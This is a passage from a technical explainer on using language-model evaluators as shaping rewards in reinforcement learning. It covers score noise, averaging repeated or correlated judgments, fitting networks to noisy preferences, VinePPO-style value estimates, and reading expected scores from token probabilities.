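Rankings also stay stable despite noisy scores because they average over many items. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini's individual verdicts changed between runs about 5% of the time, but the set of top five models was the same in all 10 runs because each model's rank was based on at least 500 verdicts. A shaping reward is computed from only two scores, so averaging does little to reduce its noise.

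Noise can put even finished answers in the wrong order when they are close in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that, over 50 repeated trials with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, while the average gap between competing answers was 0.19 to 0.36. On the same assumptions as in the table, scoring each answer once would put such a pair in the right order only 59% to 66% of the time. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared 13 evaluators on two sets of answers to 650 questions. One set came from six models of very different ability and the other from a single model. Inconsistent verdicts were about three times as common in the single-model set. They counted a verdict as inconsistent if swapping the positions of the two answers failed to reverse it, so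 the figure combines randomness with a bias toward one position.

A standard deviation of zero doesn't guarantee a useful signal either. Suppose an evaluator always rounds a state's true promise to the nearest half point. In the running example, it would report a gain of 0.5 on 60% of the steps and no gain on the other 40%. If it rounded to whole points, 70% of the steps would show no gain. The total over the episode would be about right, but many good steps would go unrewarded, and repeating the call wouldn't help because the rounding is the same each time.

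### Scores along a trajectory

Rounding can be much coarser in practice. *PROGRESSLM* (2026), a study of how vision-language models estimate progress, found that their scores often cluster around a few values, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, instead of rising smoothly. With such an evaluator, an agent could complete almost half of a task without changing the potential.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, scored recordings of real robots from 1 to 5 for progress toward a goal, changing only the wording of the goal for each recording. When they replaced descriptions of an action with descriptions of its result, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave the same recording both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) in 30% of cases. If an engineer keeps one wording throughout, the effect of that wording is a persistent error. The test covers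 only scores for whole episodes, and they note that step-by-step shaping may behave differently. The World Potential Model's evaluator scored contexts along the way, but its accuracy figures of 87% and 70% combine persistent error with noise.

The closest measurement of noise in scores of successive states comes from a different task, converting pictures of tables into HTML. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model do this conversion and then revise its output seven times, guided by an evaluator's score and list of errors. Kim also had the same outputs scored three times at temperature zero, on a scale from 0 to 100. All three scores agreed in 68.6% of cases.

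The order of a table's eight versions was barely reproducible. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.36, compared with 1 for identical rankings and an average of about 0.33 for three unrelated ones. Some of this instability is expected, because many revisions changed little or nothing. But the evaluator that guided the revisions also missed real differences. Kim measured each version's true quality on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct table. Among pairs whose true quality differed by at least 0.05, the evaluator gave equal scores to 42% on one dataset and 24% on the other.

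An agent rewarded by such an evaluator would receive zero on many steps and a reward or penalty caused partly by noise on others. This may not closely match what a real agent would receive, because Kim's revisions did not advance steadily toward a goal; on one of the two datasets, the tables got slightly worse on average.

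## How much does averaging repeated scores help?

Averaging several scores for the same state reduces the noise, but slowly. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of scores, so a noisy evaluator may need dozens of calls per state to detect the gain from one step. If the scores share part of their error, averaging may not be enough however many calls are made. Some researchers have instead fitted a network to noisy answers about many different states, which is another kind of averaging.

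### The variance of an average

Let X̄ be the average of K raw scores of the same state. If the scores are independent, their sum has variance Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², so

Var(X̄) = σ²/K.

The shaping reward γX̄′ − X̄ combines two such averages, and the factor γ multiplies the variance of the first by γ². The total is

Var(F) = (1 + γ²)σ²/K.

In the running example, γ = 1, σ = 1 and a step forward is worth 0.3 points. Averaging ten scores per state reduces the standard deviation of the shaping reward from 1.41 to 0.45 and raises the chance that its sign is right from about 58% to about 75%.

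| Scores per state (K) | Standard deviation of the shaping reward | Sign right, gain of 0.3 | Sign right, gain of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 58% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 64% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 75% | 59% |
| 30 | 0.26 | 88% | 65% |
| 61 | 0.18 | 95% | 71% |

For the sign to be right 95% of the time, the expected shaping reward d must be 1.645 standard deviations. Solving for K gives

K = (1 + γ²)(1.645σ/d)²,

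which is about 61 for a gain of 0.3 and about 540 for a gain of 0.1. Because K grows with σ², a quieter evaluator needs far fewer calls. With the standard deviations measured at temperature zero, a gain of 0.3 would take 4 scores per state at σ = 0.25, 10 at 0.39 and 18 at 0.54.

The learner also averages scores over repeated visits to a state. The one-step learner described earlier needed about 89 independent estimates to tell a step from standing still. With ten scores per state, it would need about nine averaged estimates, but the total number of calls would be the same. Averaging at each state therefore reduces only the number of environment steps, which is worthwhile for a physical robot but not for a fast simulator.

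Repeated scores must also differ for averaging to help. At temperature zero, the evaluator with an expected score of 6.1 may return 6 every time, so averaging a hundred scores would still give 6 instead of 6.1.

### When repeated scores share part of their error

Repeated scores are not always independent. Suppose a program has the evaluator write out its reasoning once and then samples ten final scores after that text. If the reasoning is too pessimistic, all ten scores will be too low. The same problem arises when one model writes a single caption for each state and another model scores that caption several times.

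Let r be the correlation between any two scores of the same state. (This differs from ρ, which relates the errors of two different states.) The sum of K scores now contains K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by K² gives

Var(X̄) = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/K.

Only the second term shrinks as K grows, so the variance can't fall below rσ². Averaging K correlated scores reduces the variance as much as averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/r.

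Even a small correlation between scores limits how much averaging helps. At r = 0.1, averaging any number of scores reduces the noise no more than averaging ten independent ones, so the sign in the running example would be right at most about 75% of the time. If r exceeds about 0.017, it can't be right 95% of the time. These figures assume that the error shared by a state's scores is specific to that state. If two successive states have the same shared error, it cancels in the difference.

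The same formula applies to persistent error. Repeated scores of a state all share the gap between the expected score and the state's true promise, so averaging cannot reduce the error below that gap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this kind of correlation in a panel of nine models and reports an average of 0.39 between their errors. By the formula, nine such votes are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, which matches the paper's own estimate. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

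*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones on one dataset, and to 2.9 and 3.4 on two others. In one comparison, 1,000 votes gave a test statistic of 2.03 when treated as independent, just past the usual threshold of 1.96, but only 1.52 when each pair of responses counted as one observation. Both papers studied groups of different models. Repeated calls to a single model probably share more of their error, because the model has the same blind spots each time.

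### Lin and colleagues: asking for the same preference several times

In 2024, researchers were already repeating questions to make a shaping reward more reliable. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, sampled pairs of consecutive states, described each pair in words and asked a language model which state was closer to the goal. They then fitted a network that scores each state, and rewarded the agent with the difference between the scores of successive states.

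The network learns through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If Φ is the network's score, the model sets the probability that state b ranks above state a to

p = 1/(1 + e^−(Φ(b) − Φ(a))).

Suppose the evaluator answers the same question several times and a share c of the answers favors b. The training loss for this pair is then

−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p),

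which is smallest at p = c. If the answers split evenly, p is ½, so the two scores are equal and the agent receives no reward for moving between the states. A larger majority produces a larger gap. (The gap is the log-odds of the vote share, a nonlinear transform with a bias of its own.)

Lin and colleagues proved the result for even splits and illustrated it with maps of the scores. When all answers were correct, the scores rose smoothly from the starting room to the goal. When every pair was split evenly, the map was flat. When only the pairs in one region were split, the scores outside that region still rose correctly.

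The proof holds the loss on all other pairs fixed, which isn't possible in a real network. If other comparisons clearly place b above a, the network's scores have to be a compromise. The method also treats disagreement as the sign of error, so an evaluator that gives the same wrong answer all five times produces a confident penalty for a good step.

#### Accuracy of the answers

The main tests used three grid worlds in which an agent walks to a target past zero, one or two locked doors. Lin and colleagues checked each evaluator on 1,000 pairs of states per world. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of pairs the language model ranked correctly, and the second is the percentage for the network trained on its answers.

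| Evaluator | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69 → 77 | 54 → 55 | 58 → 66 |
| Mixtral | 76 → 89 | 65 → 74 | 60 → 66 |
| Llama-3 70B | 93 → 98 | 89 → 97 | 90 → 96 |
| GPT-4 | 100 → 100 | 98 → 98 | 99 → 99 |

With one query per pair, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B gave answers good enough to train the agent quickly. With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, the agent failed in both worlds with locked doors. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes on such simple maps. The weaker models' results are still informative because stronger models might have similar error rates on harder tasks.

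#### The synthetic test and its independent errors

Lin and colleagues tested how many queries a weak evaluator needs by simulating its answers for the world with two locked doors. They made several copies of the correct rankings and flipped a fixed percentage of the answers at random in each copy. When the answers were 60% accurate, the agent's return was about zero with one query per pair and almost optimal with ten. Fewer queries were needed when the answers were more accurate.

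Simple arithmetic explains much of the improvement. If each of ten answers is independently right with probability 0.6, the majority is right for 63% of pairs and wrong for 17%, and the other 20% are ties. Ties do little harm because they push the two scores together. Excluding ties, the majority is right for 79% of pairs.

But this depends on the errors being independent from one copy to the next. A real evaluator tends to judge some pairs correctly and to repeat the same error on others. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half. Its overall accuracy is again 60%. With many queries, the majority vote becomes right on the first half and wrong on the second, so repetition lowers the accuracy to 50%.

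The test with a real evaluator is therefore more informative. Lin and colleagues asked Mixtral to rank each pair five times, using 1,800 pairs in the world without doors, 2,200 in the world with one door and 1,000 in each of two simulated control tasks. Across five random seeds, score differences based on five queries gave the fastest learning and the highest returns in all four tasks, so some of Mixtral's errors evidently varied between calls. The gain was largest with one locked door, where its single answers were 65% accurate. However, the five-query runs used five times as many answers, and no run used the extra calls to rank new pairs instead.

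Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, extended the method to teams by asking for a separate ranking from each agent's point of view. In a task where two agents must press two switches, the team reached the optimal return with four synthetic answers per pair at 80% accuracy. At 70% accuracy, training failed with one answer per pair and partly succeeded with four. The errors in the synthetic answers were again independent across repeated answers. With a compressed version of Llama-3.1 70B, learning was faster and steadier with two queries than with one in two of the three tasks, and one query already worked well in the third.

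#### Is the reward really potential-based?

Müller and Kudenko object that this method departs from potential-based shaping and can therefore teach a suboptimal policy. The reason is the missing discount factor. Lin and colleagues use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), although their grid-world agents discount future rewards at γ = 0.99. One can write their reward as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is the proper shaping reward. The last term is a bonus for being in a high-scoring state, and it can change which policy is best. An agent that steps up by 3 points and back down gains 3 − 0.99 × 3 = 0.03 per round trip, a small version of the bicycle problem. Lin and colleagues subtract a constant penalty per step in most tasks, which removes this gain if the penalty exceeds about 0.015.

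The objection is correct, but restoring γ alone would not fix the method. Lin and colleagues seem to train on the score differences and the penalty, without the task reward. With a proper shaping reward and a final potential of zero, the differences would add up to −Φ(s₀) for every policy, leaving only the penalty to learn from. Their score differences therefore have to define the task as well as guide the agent. Müller and Kudenko keep the task reward, so they can use the proper formula.

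### VinePPO: averaging the outcomes of several completions

Averaging has also had a thorough test in training language models to solve mathematics problems. The standard method there was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO uses a learned value network to predict, from a partial solution, how likely the model is to reach the right answer. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced this network with direct sampling. From each intermediate step they let the model finish the solution K times, and took the fraction of correct answers as the value V̂ of that step. The credit for a step is

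r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

which has the same form as a shaping reward added to the task reward.

The noise here comes from the model's own continuations instead of an evaluator's opinion. If the true chance of success is θ, each completion scores 1 or 0 with variance θ(1 − θ), and the average of K completions has variance θ(1 − θ)/K. Averaging works about as well here as it can, because an automatic check against the known answer decides each score. This leaves almost no persistent error, so the average converges to the right value.

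Kazemnejad and colleagues compared K = 1, 3 and 9 on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with K on both of their datasets, though even small values worked well. On the harder dataset, larger K also reached a given accuracy in less time, even though each update took longer. With K = 9, they matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on this model and in about two thirds of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model.

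Between 70% and 90% of the VinePPO estimates, each from nine completions, were within 0.05 of the average of 256 completions, while the value network started low and reached about 65%. How close nine completions can get depends on how the values are distributed. At θ = 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both off by more than 0.05. The high figure must therefore come from steps where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so that the variance is close to zero. For a step that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, nine completions before the step and nine after it show a gain only about 74% of the time, and a tie or a loss otherwise.

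### What has changed since VinePPO

Later methods are meant to get more from each completion. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates values only at the boundaries of longer segments, and one version arranges the completions in a tree so that it can also train on them. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language-model judge compares several attempts at a task and picks one segment that may have been decisive. The program then samples completions only at the two ends of that segment. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) notes that sampling from every step takes a lot of computation when solutions are long, and returns to learned value networks.

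Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ForkGRPO*, accept that some noise will remain and reduce its influence. They average M continuations at each chosen point and take differences, as in VinePPO. For outcomes of 0 or 1, the mean squared error of such a difference is at most 0.5/M. They multiply each difference Δ by

Δ²/(Δ² + 0.5/M),

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. With M = 8, a change of 0.125, which is one extra success in eight, keeps only 20% of its size, while a change of 0.5 keeps 80%. A faster version starts with a few continuations and adds more only where the first outcomes differ, which cut the cost of sampling by a factor of 1.76 with little effect on accuracy. An engineer could apply the same rule to an evaluator, with extra calls only for states whose first scores disagree. ForkGRPO beat its closest predecessor by 0.75 percentage points on average over four benchmarks,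 but it also trains on the continuations, so the better credit may explain only part of the gain.

The largest change is in how researchers count the cost. Singh and colleagues gave step-level credit and plain outcome-only training the same budget on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With four continuations per cut, the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. In the time it took outcome-only training to make 584 updates, measured in tokens, the step-level method made 50. It was 1.5 points more accurate after equal numbers of updates, but well behind on equal budgets:

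| Continuations per cut | Accuracy difference at equal tokens | Accuracy difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |

More averaging made the result worse in Singh and colleagues' test, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues found that it helped. The two tests used different baselines. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared time against PPO, which has to train a value network. When they compared against simpler methods, they matched the number of training solutions but did not count the extra completions. Singh and colleagues compared against a method that needs neither a value network nor completions. Random variation between completions also caused only a small part of the noise in their updates, so averaging could remove little of it.

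An evaluator call can take less compute than a full continuation, and in a slow environment the agent's own steps may take the most time. The general lesson still applies to shaping. If other sources contribute a variance of ω² to each update, the total is (1 + γ²)σ²/K + ω², and raising K helps little once the first term is well below the second.

### Fitting a network averages over similar states

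A program can also average without repeating any question, by fitting a straight line through one score from each state. The standard error of the slope is σ√(12/(N³ − N)), where N is the number of states. For the 34 states along the path in the running example, this is about 0.017, so 34 calls are enough to estimate the gain of 0.3 per step to within about 6%. Averaging 61 scores at every state would take more than 2,000 calls and still give the wrong sign for one step in twenty.

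The line does so well because it gives every step the same value, but this would also hide a real wrong turn. A neural network relies on a weaker assumption, that similar states have similar potentials, so it averages over smaller neighborhoods. The remaining errors are similar for neighboring states and mostly cancel in the shaping reward. In all nine cases with the three weaker evaluators, the networks of Lin and colleagues ranked states better than the answers they learned from, probably because this averaging let correct answers about similar pairs outweigh the mistakes.

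Müller and Kudenko's system, VLM-PBRS, relies on this almost entirely. It draws random pairs of images from the agent's past experience and queries the model once about each pair. Random pairs are often far apart in the task, so they are easier to rank than consecutive states, and the network estimates the small differences between neighbors. The labels were still poor, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 59% on four simulated robot-arm tasks and from 60% to 75% on three kitchen tasks with a different model. Always choosing the same position in the pair would score 49.5%. Learning was faster than with the sparse reward in all seven tasks, but only slightly faster in the two where accuracy was below that baseline, opening a drawer and opening a door.

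To see how accurate the labels need to be, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with correct labels and flipped a fixed share of them at random. They trained 20 agents on the door task at each level of accuracy. Agents generally learned faster with more accurate labels, and the benefit was clear from 60% upward. Lin and colleagues needed ten answers per pair at 60% accuracy, whereas one was enough here. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a steady supply of new pairs can evidently replace repeated queries about the same pair. As in the earlier synthetic tests, the flips were independent, which favors any form of averaging. Agents whose labels were always wrong started slowly but still learned the task, as the 1999 theorem suggests they would.

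A second test varied the number of labels. The system requests a new batch every 4,000 steps, so over a million steps, batches of 5, 10, 20 and 40 provide roughly 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 labels. Batches of 5 gave the slowest learning in all four robot-arm tasks. The other three sizes performed about the same, and Müller and Kudenko chose 20. Performance would level off like this once the network had averaged out most of the random error and mainly persistent error remained. It could also level off because the potential was already good enough for these tasks. The smallest batch did worst even in the drawer and door tasks, where the labels contained almost no information about the goal, so the number of labels may also affect learning in another way, perhaps through exploration.

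Random pairs also turn one kind of persistent error into noise. In the window task, the model chose the second image in 94% of its answers. Because each image is equally likely to come first or second, this bias helps and hurts every image equally often, and the network averages it out. But most labels carry little information, so the system needs many of them.

The same reasoning shows how to divide a fixed number of calls. Suppose each state's score has its own persistent error with variance τ², independent from state to state, in addition to the sampling noise. Averaging over n similar states with K scores each gives a variance of (τ² + σ²/K)/n. With a budget of B = nK calls, this equals

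(Kτ² + σ²)/B,

which is smallest at K = 1. When a network supplies the potential and new states are easy to collect, it is therefore better to ask about a new state than to repeat a question. Repetition makes more sense when states are scarce, or when the program uses the raw scores directly and needs a precise score for the state the agent is in now.

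## When can the expected score be read from the model's token probabilities?

A program with access to the evaluator's token probabilities can calculate the expected score in a single call instead of estimating it from samples. If the evaluator gives its score directly, this removes all the sampling noise. If it writes out its reasoning first, the calculation removes only the noise from the final token, which may be a small part of the total noise.

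### The formula and a five-point example

Let p_k be the probability of the token for score k at the position where the score appears. The read-out is

R = Σ k p_k / Σ p_k,

with both sums running over the allowed scores. The denominator is the total probability of the score tokens. It is usually a little below 1, because the model also gives some probability to other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence.

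The idea of reading an expected score from token probabilities spread with G-Eval, a method for grading generated text that Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the method. GPT-4's interface did not provide token probabilities at the time, so the G-Eval team estimated them from repeated samples, which brings back some of the sampling noise.

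Suppose an evaluator scores two successive states from 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

| Token | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the first state, the numerator is 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.75 + 2.00 + 0.75 = 3.59. Dividing by 0.95 gives 3.78. The second state gives 3.72/0.95 = 3.92, so the gain is 0.14. That is about 3% of the width of the scale, the same share as one step in the running example. At temperature zero, the evaluator would return 4 for both states, and the agent would get no shaping reward for the step. Sampled scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so it would take about 185 samples per state for the averages to get the sign of the gain right 95% of the time.

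If we draw scores at temperature 1 and discard any answer that isn't a score, each remaining answer is score k with probability p_k/Σp. The average of the remaining scores therefore approaches the read-out R as the number of draws grows. In the earlier notation, R is φ(s) and ε is zero.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same argument for benchmarks. When a model answers a question with one token, the probability of the correct token can replace a grade of 0 or 1. If the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, this reduces the variance of the benchmark average by two thirds, and the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Averaging the grades of two samples per question instead reduces the variance by one third, and averaging six reduces it by five ninths.

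The read-out also helps with two earlier problems. A program can store it for the whole training run without making sampling noise permanent. When server load changes the rounding, the read-out changes only by a similarly tiny amount, even if a different token becomes the most probable.

### What spoils the equality

First, the probabilities and the samples must use the same temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the first state above, the average of many samples is 3.78 at T = 1, 3.87 at T = 0.5 and 4 at T = 0. Each of these is a valid potential, but a program shouldn't mix temperatures within a run.

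Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for reading the expected score from the token probabilities, because it reduces sampling noise but adds a persistent error to each score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against it and gives two examples with true/false questions. If the expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero rounds each of them to 0 or 1, which triples their variance from 1/12 to 1/4. If they are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the rounding also shifts their mean from 2/3 to 3/4.

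Some interfaces return only the most probable tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which reads a yes-or-no verdict from token probabilities, mentions a commercial service that returns at most 20. Twenty tokens are enough for a five-point scale but can leave out most of a 0-to-100 scale. If the missing scores have total probability m and average M, the read-out R is off by m(R − M). With 3% of the probability missing and the missing scores averaging 20 points below R, the read-out is 0.6 points too high. This error cancels in the shaping reward if it is the same for the next state, but it can change between states as tokens near the cut-off enter or leave the list.

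The read-out fails more drastically when a score takes up several tokens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that its evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B, almost always produced a single digit as the first token of a 0-to-100 score. The read-out would have turned 85 into 8, and a minimum-quality filter would then have rejected every response without any error message. The researchers caught the problem in a check before the main runs and switched to generated scores in a fixed format, which were round numbers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the read-out on the same scale with GPT-4o, treating each number as one token, so an engineer has to check whether each model writes a score as a single token.

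Even the running example's 0-to-10 scale fails if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, because 10 then begins with the token "1" and a state that has reached the goal would score about 1 instead of 10. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this. For a longer number such as 85, one can multiply the probability of "8" by the probability of "5" after "8", but this takes another model evaluation for each plausible first digit.

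Finally, if a program doesn't divide by Σp, a change in format will look like a change in progress. Suppose the non-score tokens in the first state had a total probability of 0.10 instead of 0.05, and the score tokens kept the same relative probabilities. The undivided sum would fall from 3.59 to 3.40, a larger change than the gain from the whole step. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *TrustJudge* that G-Eval-style scores can have this defect.

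Dividing by the total probability of the score tokens fixes this only if those tokens hold most of the probability. If the evaluator is 70% likely to begin an explanation, the expected score describes only the other 30% of cases. To avoid this, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, look for a position where score tokens have more than half of the probability when the expected format doesn't show where the score is. For direct scores from open models, they write the start of the answer themselves so that a number comes next. The same score can also correspond to several tokens, for example with and without a leading space, so *Auditing the Judge* adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express each verdict.

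### When the evaluator reasons before scoring

Suppose half of the evaluator's reasoning texts mention that the drawer is stuck. The final score averages 5.2 after those texts and 7.0 after the others, so the expected score is 6.1. But calculating the average from the token probabilities at the end of one text gives 5.2 or 7.0, depending on whether that text mentions the stuck drawer.

Let Z be the reasoning text. The variance of a raw score splits into two parts:

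σ² = Var(E[X | Z]) + E[Var(X | Z)] = σ_R² + σ_F².

The first part, σ_R², is the variance of the average final score across texts. The second, σ_F², is the variance of the final token for a fixed text, averaged over texts. In the drawer example, σ_R² is 0.9² = 0.81. If the final token adds a variance of 0.2, the total is about 1, as in the running example. The read-out replaces X with E[X | Z], so it removes σ_F² and leaves σ_R².

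This is an instance of Rao–Blackwellization, a standard way to make a random estimate more precise by holding part of the randomness fixed and averaging over the rest exactly instead of by sampling. The mean stays the same, because averaging the averages gives the overall average. The variance can't rise, because exact averaging removes the variance that sampling the rest would add. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same step for policy gradients. Textbooks usually state the theorem for a sufficient statistic, a special kind of summary of the data, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that the variance guarantee holds without one.

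*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) applies the idea to training language models. The usual method samples a reasoning text and an answer, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. The paper's method samples only the reasoning and uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward. The paper proves that this gives a gradient estimate with lower variance. Sampling the reasoning still adds noise, as it does for an evaluator.

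With M independent reasoning texts and a read-out after each, the variance of the average is σ_R²/M. Suppose the final token accounts for 20% of the variance in the running example. The program then needs about 49 texts per state to get the sign of a 0.3-point gain right 95% of the time, compared with 61 without the read-out. With a single text, the read-out raises the chance of a correct sign only from 58% to 59%. If the final token accounted for 80% of the variance, 13 texts per state would be enough to reach 95%.

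The split also explains why averaging several scores after one text has limited benefit. The correlation r between such scores is σ_R²/σ², or 0.8 here, and the read-out equals the average of infinitely many of them. To measure the split for a particular evaluator, one can generate a few dozen reasoning texts for the same state and take a read-out after each. The variance between the read-outs estimates σ_R², and the average variance of the token distributions estimates σ_F².

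### Wang, Zhang and Choi on reasoning and the score distribution

An engineer can choose between a direct score, which has no sampling noise, and a score given after reasoning, which has some. The noisier option is worthwhile only if the reasoning makes the expected score more accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this on two sets of answer pairs that people had labeled, RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and MT-Bench (1,132 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous). Four evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 9, with or without first writing a short explanation. A pair counted as one point if the better answer scored higher and half a point if the scores tied.

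They compared the mean of the score distribution (the read-out) with its mode (the most probable score). The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench when the evaluator saw one answer at a time, the setting closest to scoring a state.

| Evaluator | Reasoned, mode | Reasoned, mean | Direct, mode | Direct, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
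| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

The mean was better than the mode in all eight comparisons here, and in 92 of 120 across all the settings tested. Almost all of the advantage came from breaking ties. With direct scores, the mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time. Since a tie counts as half a point, this adds about 3.7 and 6.7 percentage points, close to the full gains of 4.0 and 7.1.

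This is encouraging for shaping, where neighboring states would often tie. However, the pairs were finished answers, and we can't infer from an accuracy of about 70% on tied pairs whether the read-out rises reliably by a few hundredths of the scale at each step.

Removing the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by an average of 6.5 points in this table, but that of the mode by only 1.4. This is probably because an explanation commits the evaluator to one view, which sharpens the distribution of the final score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's final-token distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 for direct scores and 0.039 after an explanation. For Llama, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060. The sharper the distribution, the less information the mean adds to the mode. If the evaluator is nearly certain of a 6 for each of ten states, the mean will also be close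 to 6 for all ten.

These figures measure only the spread at the final token. Wang, Zhang and Choi generated one explanation per answer by always taking the most probable token, so they did not observe σ_R². The spread lost at the final token may have moved into differences between explanations. If GPT-4o's total variance were the same with reasoning as without, the final token would account for roughly (0.039/0.103)², or 14%, of it, so the 20% assumed above is plausible.

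Reasoning did mostly help the smaller models when they had to name the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, below the 50% that guessing would give. The test also used older models and only one reasoning prompt in each setting, and it did not average over several explanations. For a state whose value depends on several facts, such as which key opens which door, a current model might gain far more accuracy from reasoning than these models did.

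### Reading out preferences

The formula also works for preferences between two states. In the training loss of Lin and colleagues, c is the share of repeated answers that favor the second state. If the evaluator answers directly, c is the probability of the token for "second" divided by the combined probability of the tokens for both options, so one call gives the value that repeated queries would approach. This value includes any bias toward one position, so the program should ask in both orders and average the results.

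Wang, Zhang and Choi found that weak evaluators are more accurate when the probabilities from both answer orders are combined before a verdict is picked. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to choose between two answers or call a tie, showing it the answers in both orders. Picking the most probable verdict in each order and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while adding the probabilities first gave 73.1%. When the two verdicts conflict, their probabilities still show which preference was stronger. GPT-4o, already at 88.1%, gained only 0.3 points.

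TrustJudge uses the same kind of sum to make preferences more consistent. It measures inconsistency as the share of groups of four answers that contain a contradiction, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 20.3% to 3.8%. Fewer contradictions should make it easier to fit one potential to all the comparisons.

### TrustJudge and the limits of a consistency measure

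To score a single answer, TrustJudge prompts the model for a score on a 100-point scale, computes the expected score from the token probabilities and converts it to a five-point scale. Wang, Song and colleagues measured how often the scores of two answers conflicted with the same evaluator's direct comparison of them. With Llama-3.1-70B, the conflict rate was 23.3% for ordinary five-point scores, 15.8% for a G-Eval-style sum and 14.9% for TrustJudge. With GPT-4o, the rates were 28.0%, 23.2% and 22.6%.

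These numbers probably overstate the improvement. A tie in the scores counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and a read-out almost never produces an exact tie. Adding a tiny random number to each score would also resolve about half of these conflicts, without adding any information. The accuracy figures of Wang, Zhang and Choi do not have this problem, because they count a tie as half a point, which is also what random tie-breaking would score on average.

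The read-out or the finer scale sometimes helped little or made things worse. On the five-point scale, the read-out lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's conflict rate only from 24.4% to 24.0%. Changing from the five-point to the 100-point scale raised Llama-3.1-70B's rate from 17.1% to 17.9%. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, the full method lowered the rate from 58.8% to 49.3%, still about twice the ordinary version's 23.8%.

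TrustJudge also prints a misleading formula, which applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves. Taken literally, this makes the weights almost equal, so the first state in the worked example would score 3.15 instead of 3.78. On a 100-point scale, even complete certainty could not move the score by even two points. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which gives the plain read-out if the logits are logarithms of the probabilities. That version is the better one to implement.

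Wang, Song and colleagues also used the scores for training. They labeled answers to 5,000 questions, trained two models on the resulting preferences, and had GPT-4o compare the models' answers with a standard set of reference answers. Compared with ordinary five-point scores, the 100-point read-out raised the win rate from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting for answer length reduced the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 points. The experiment changed both the scale and the read-out, so it does not show how much each contributed.

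### The evaluator's average opinion, errors included

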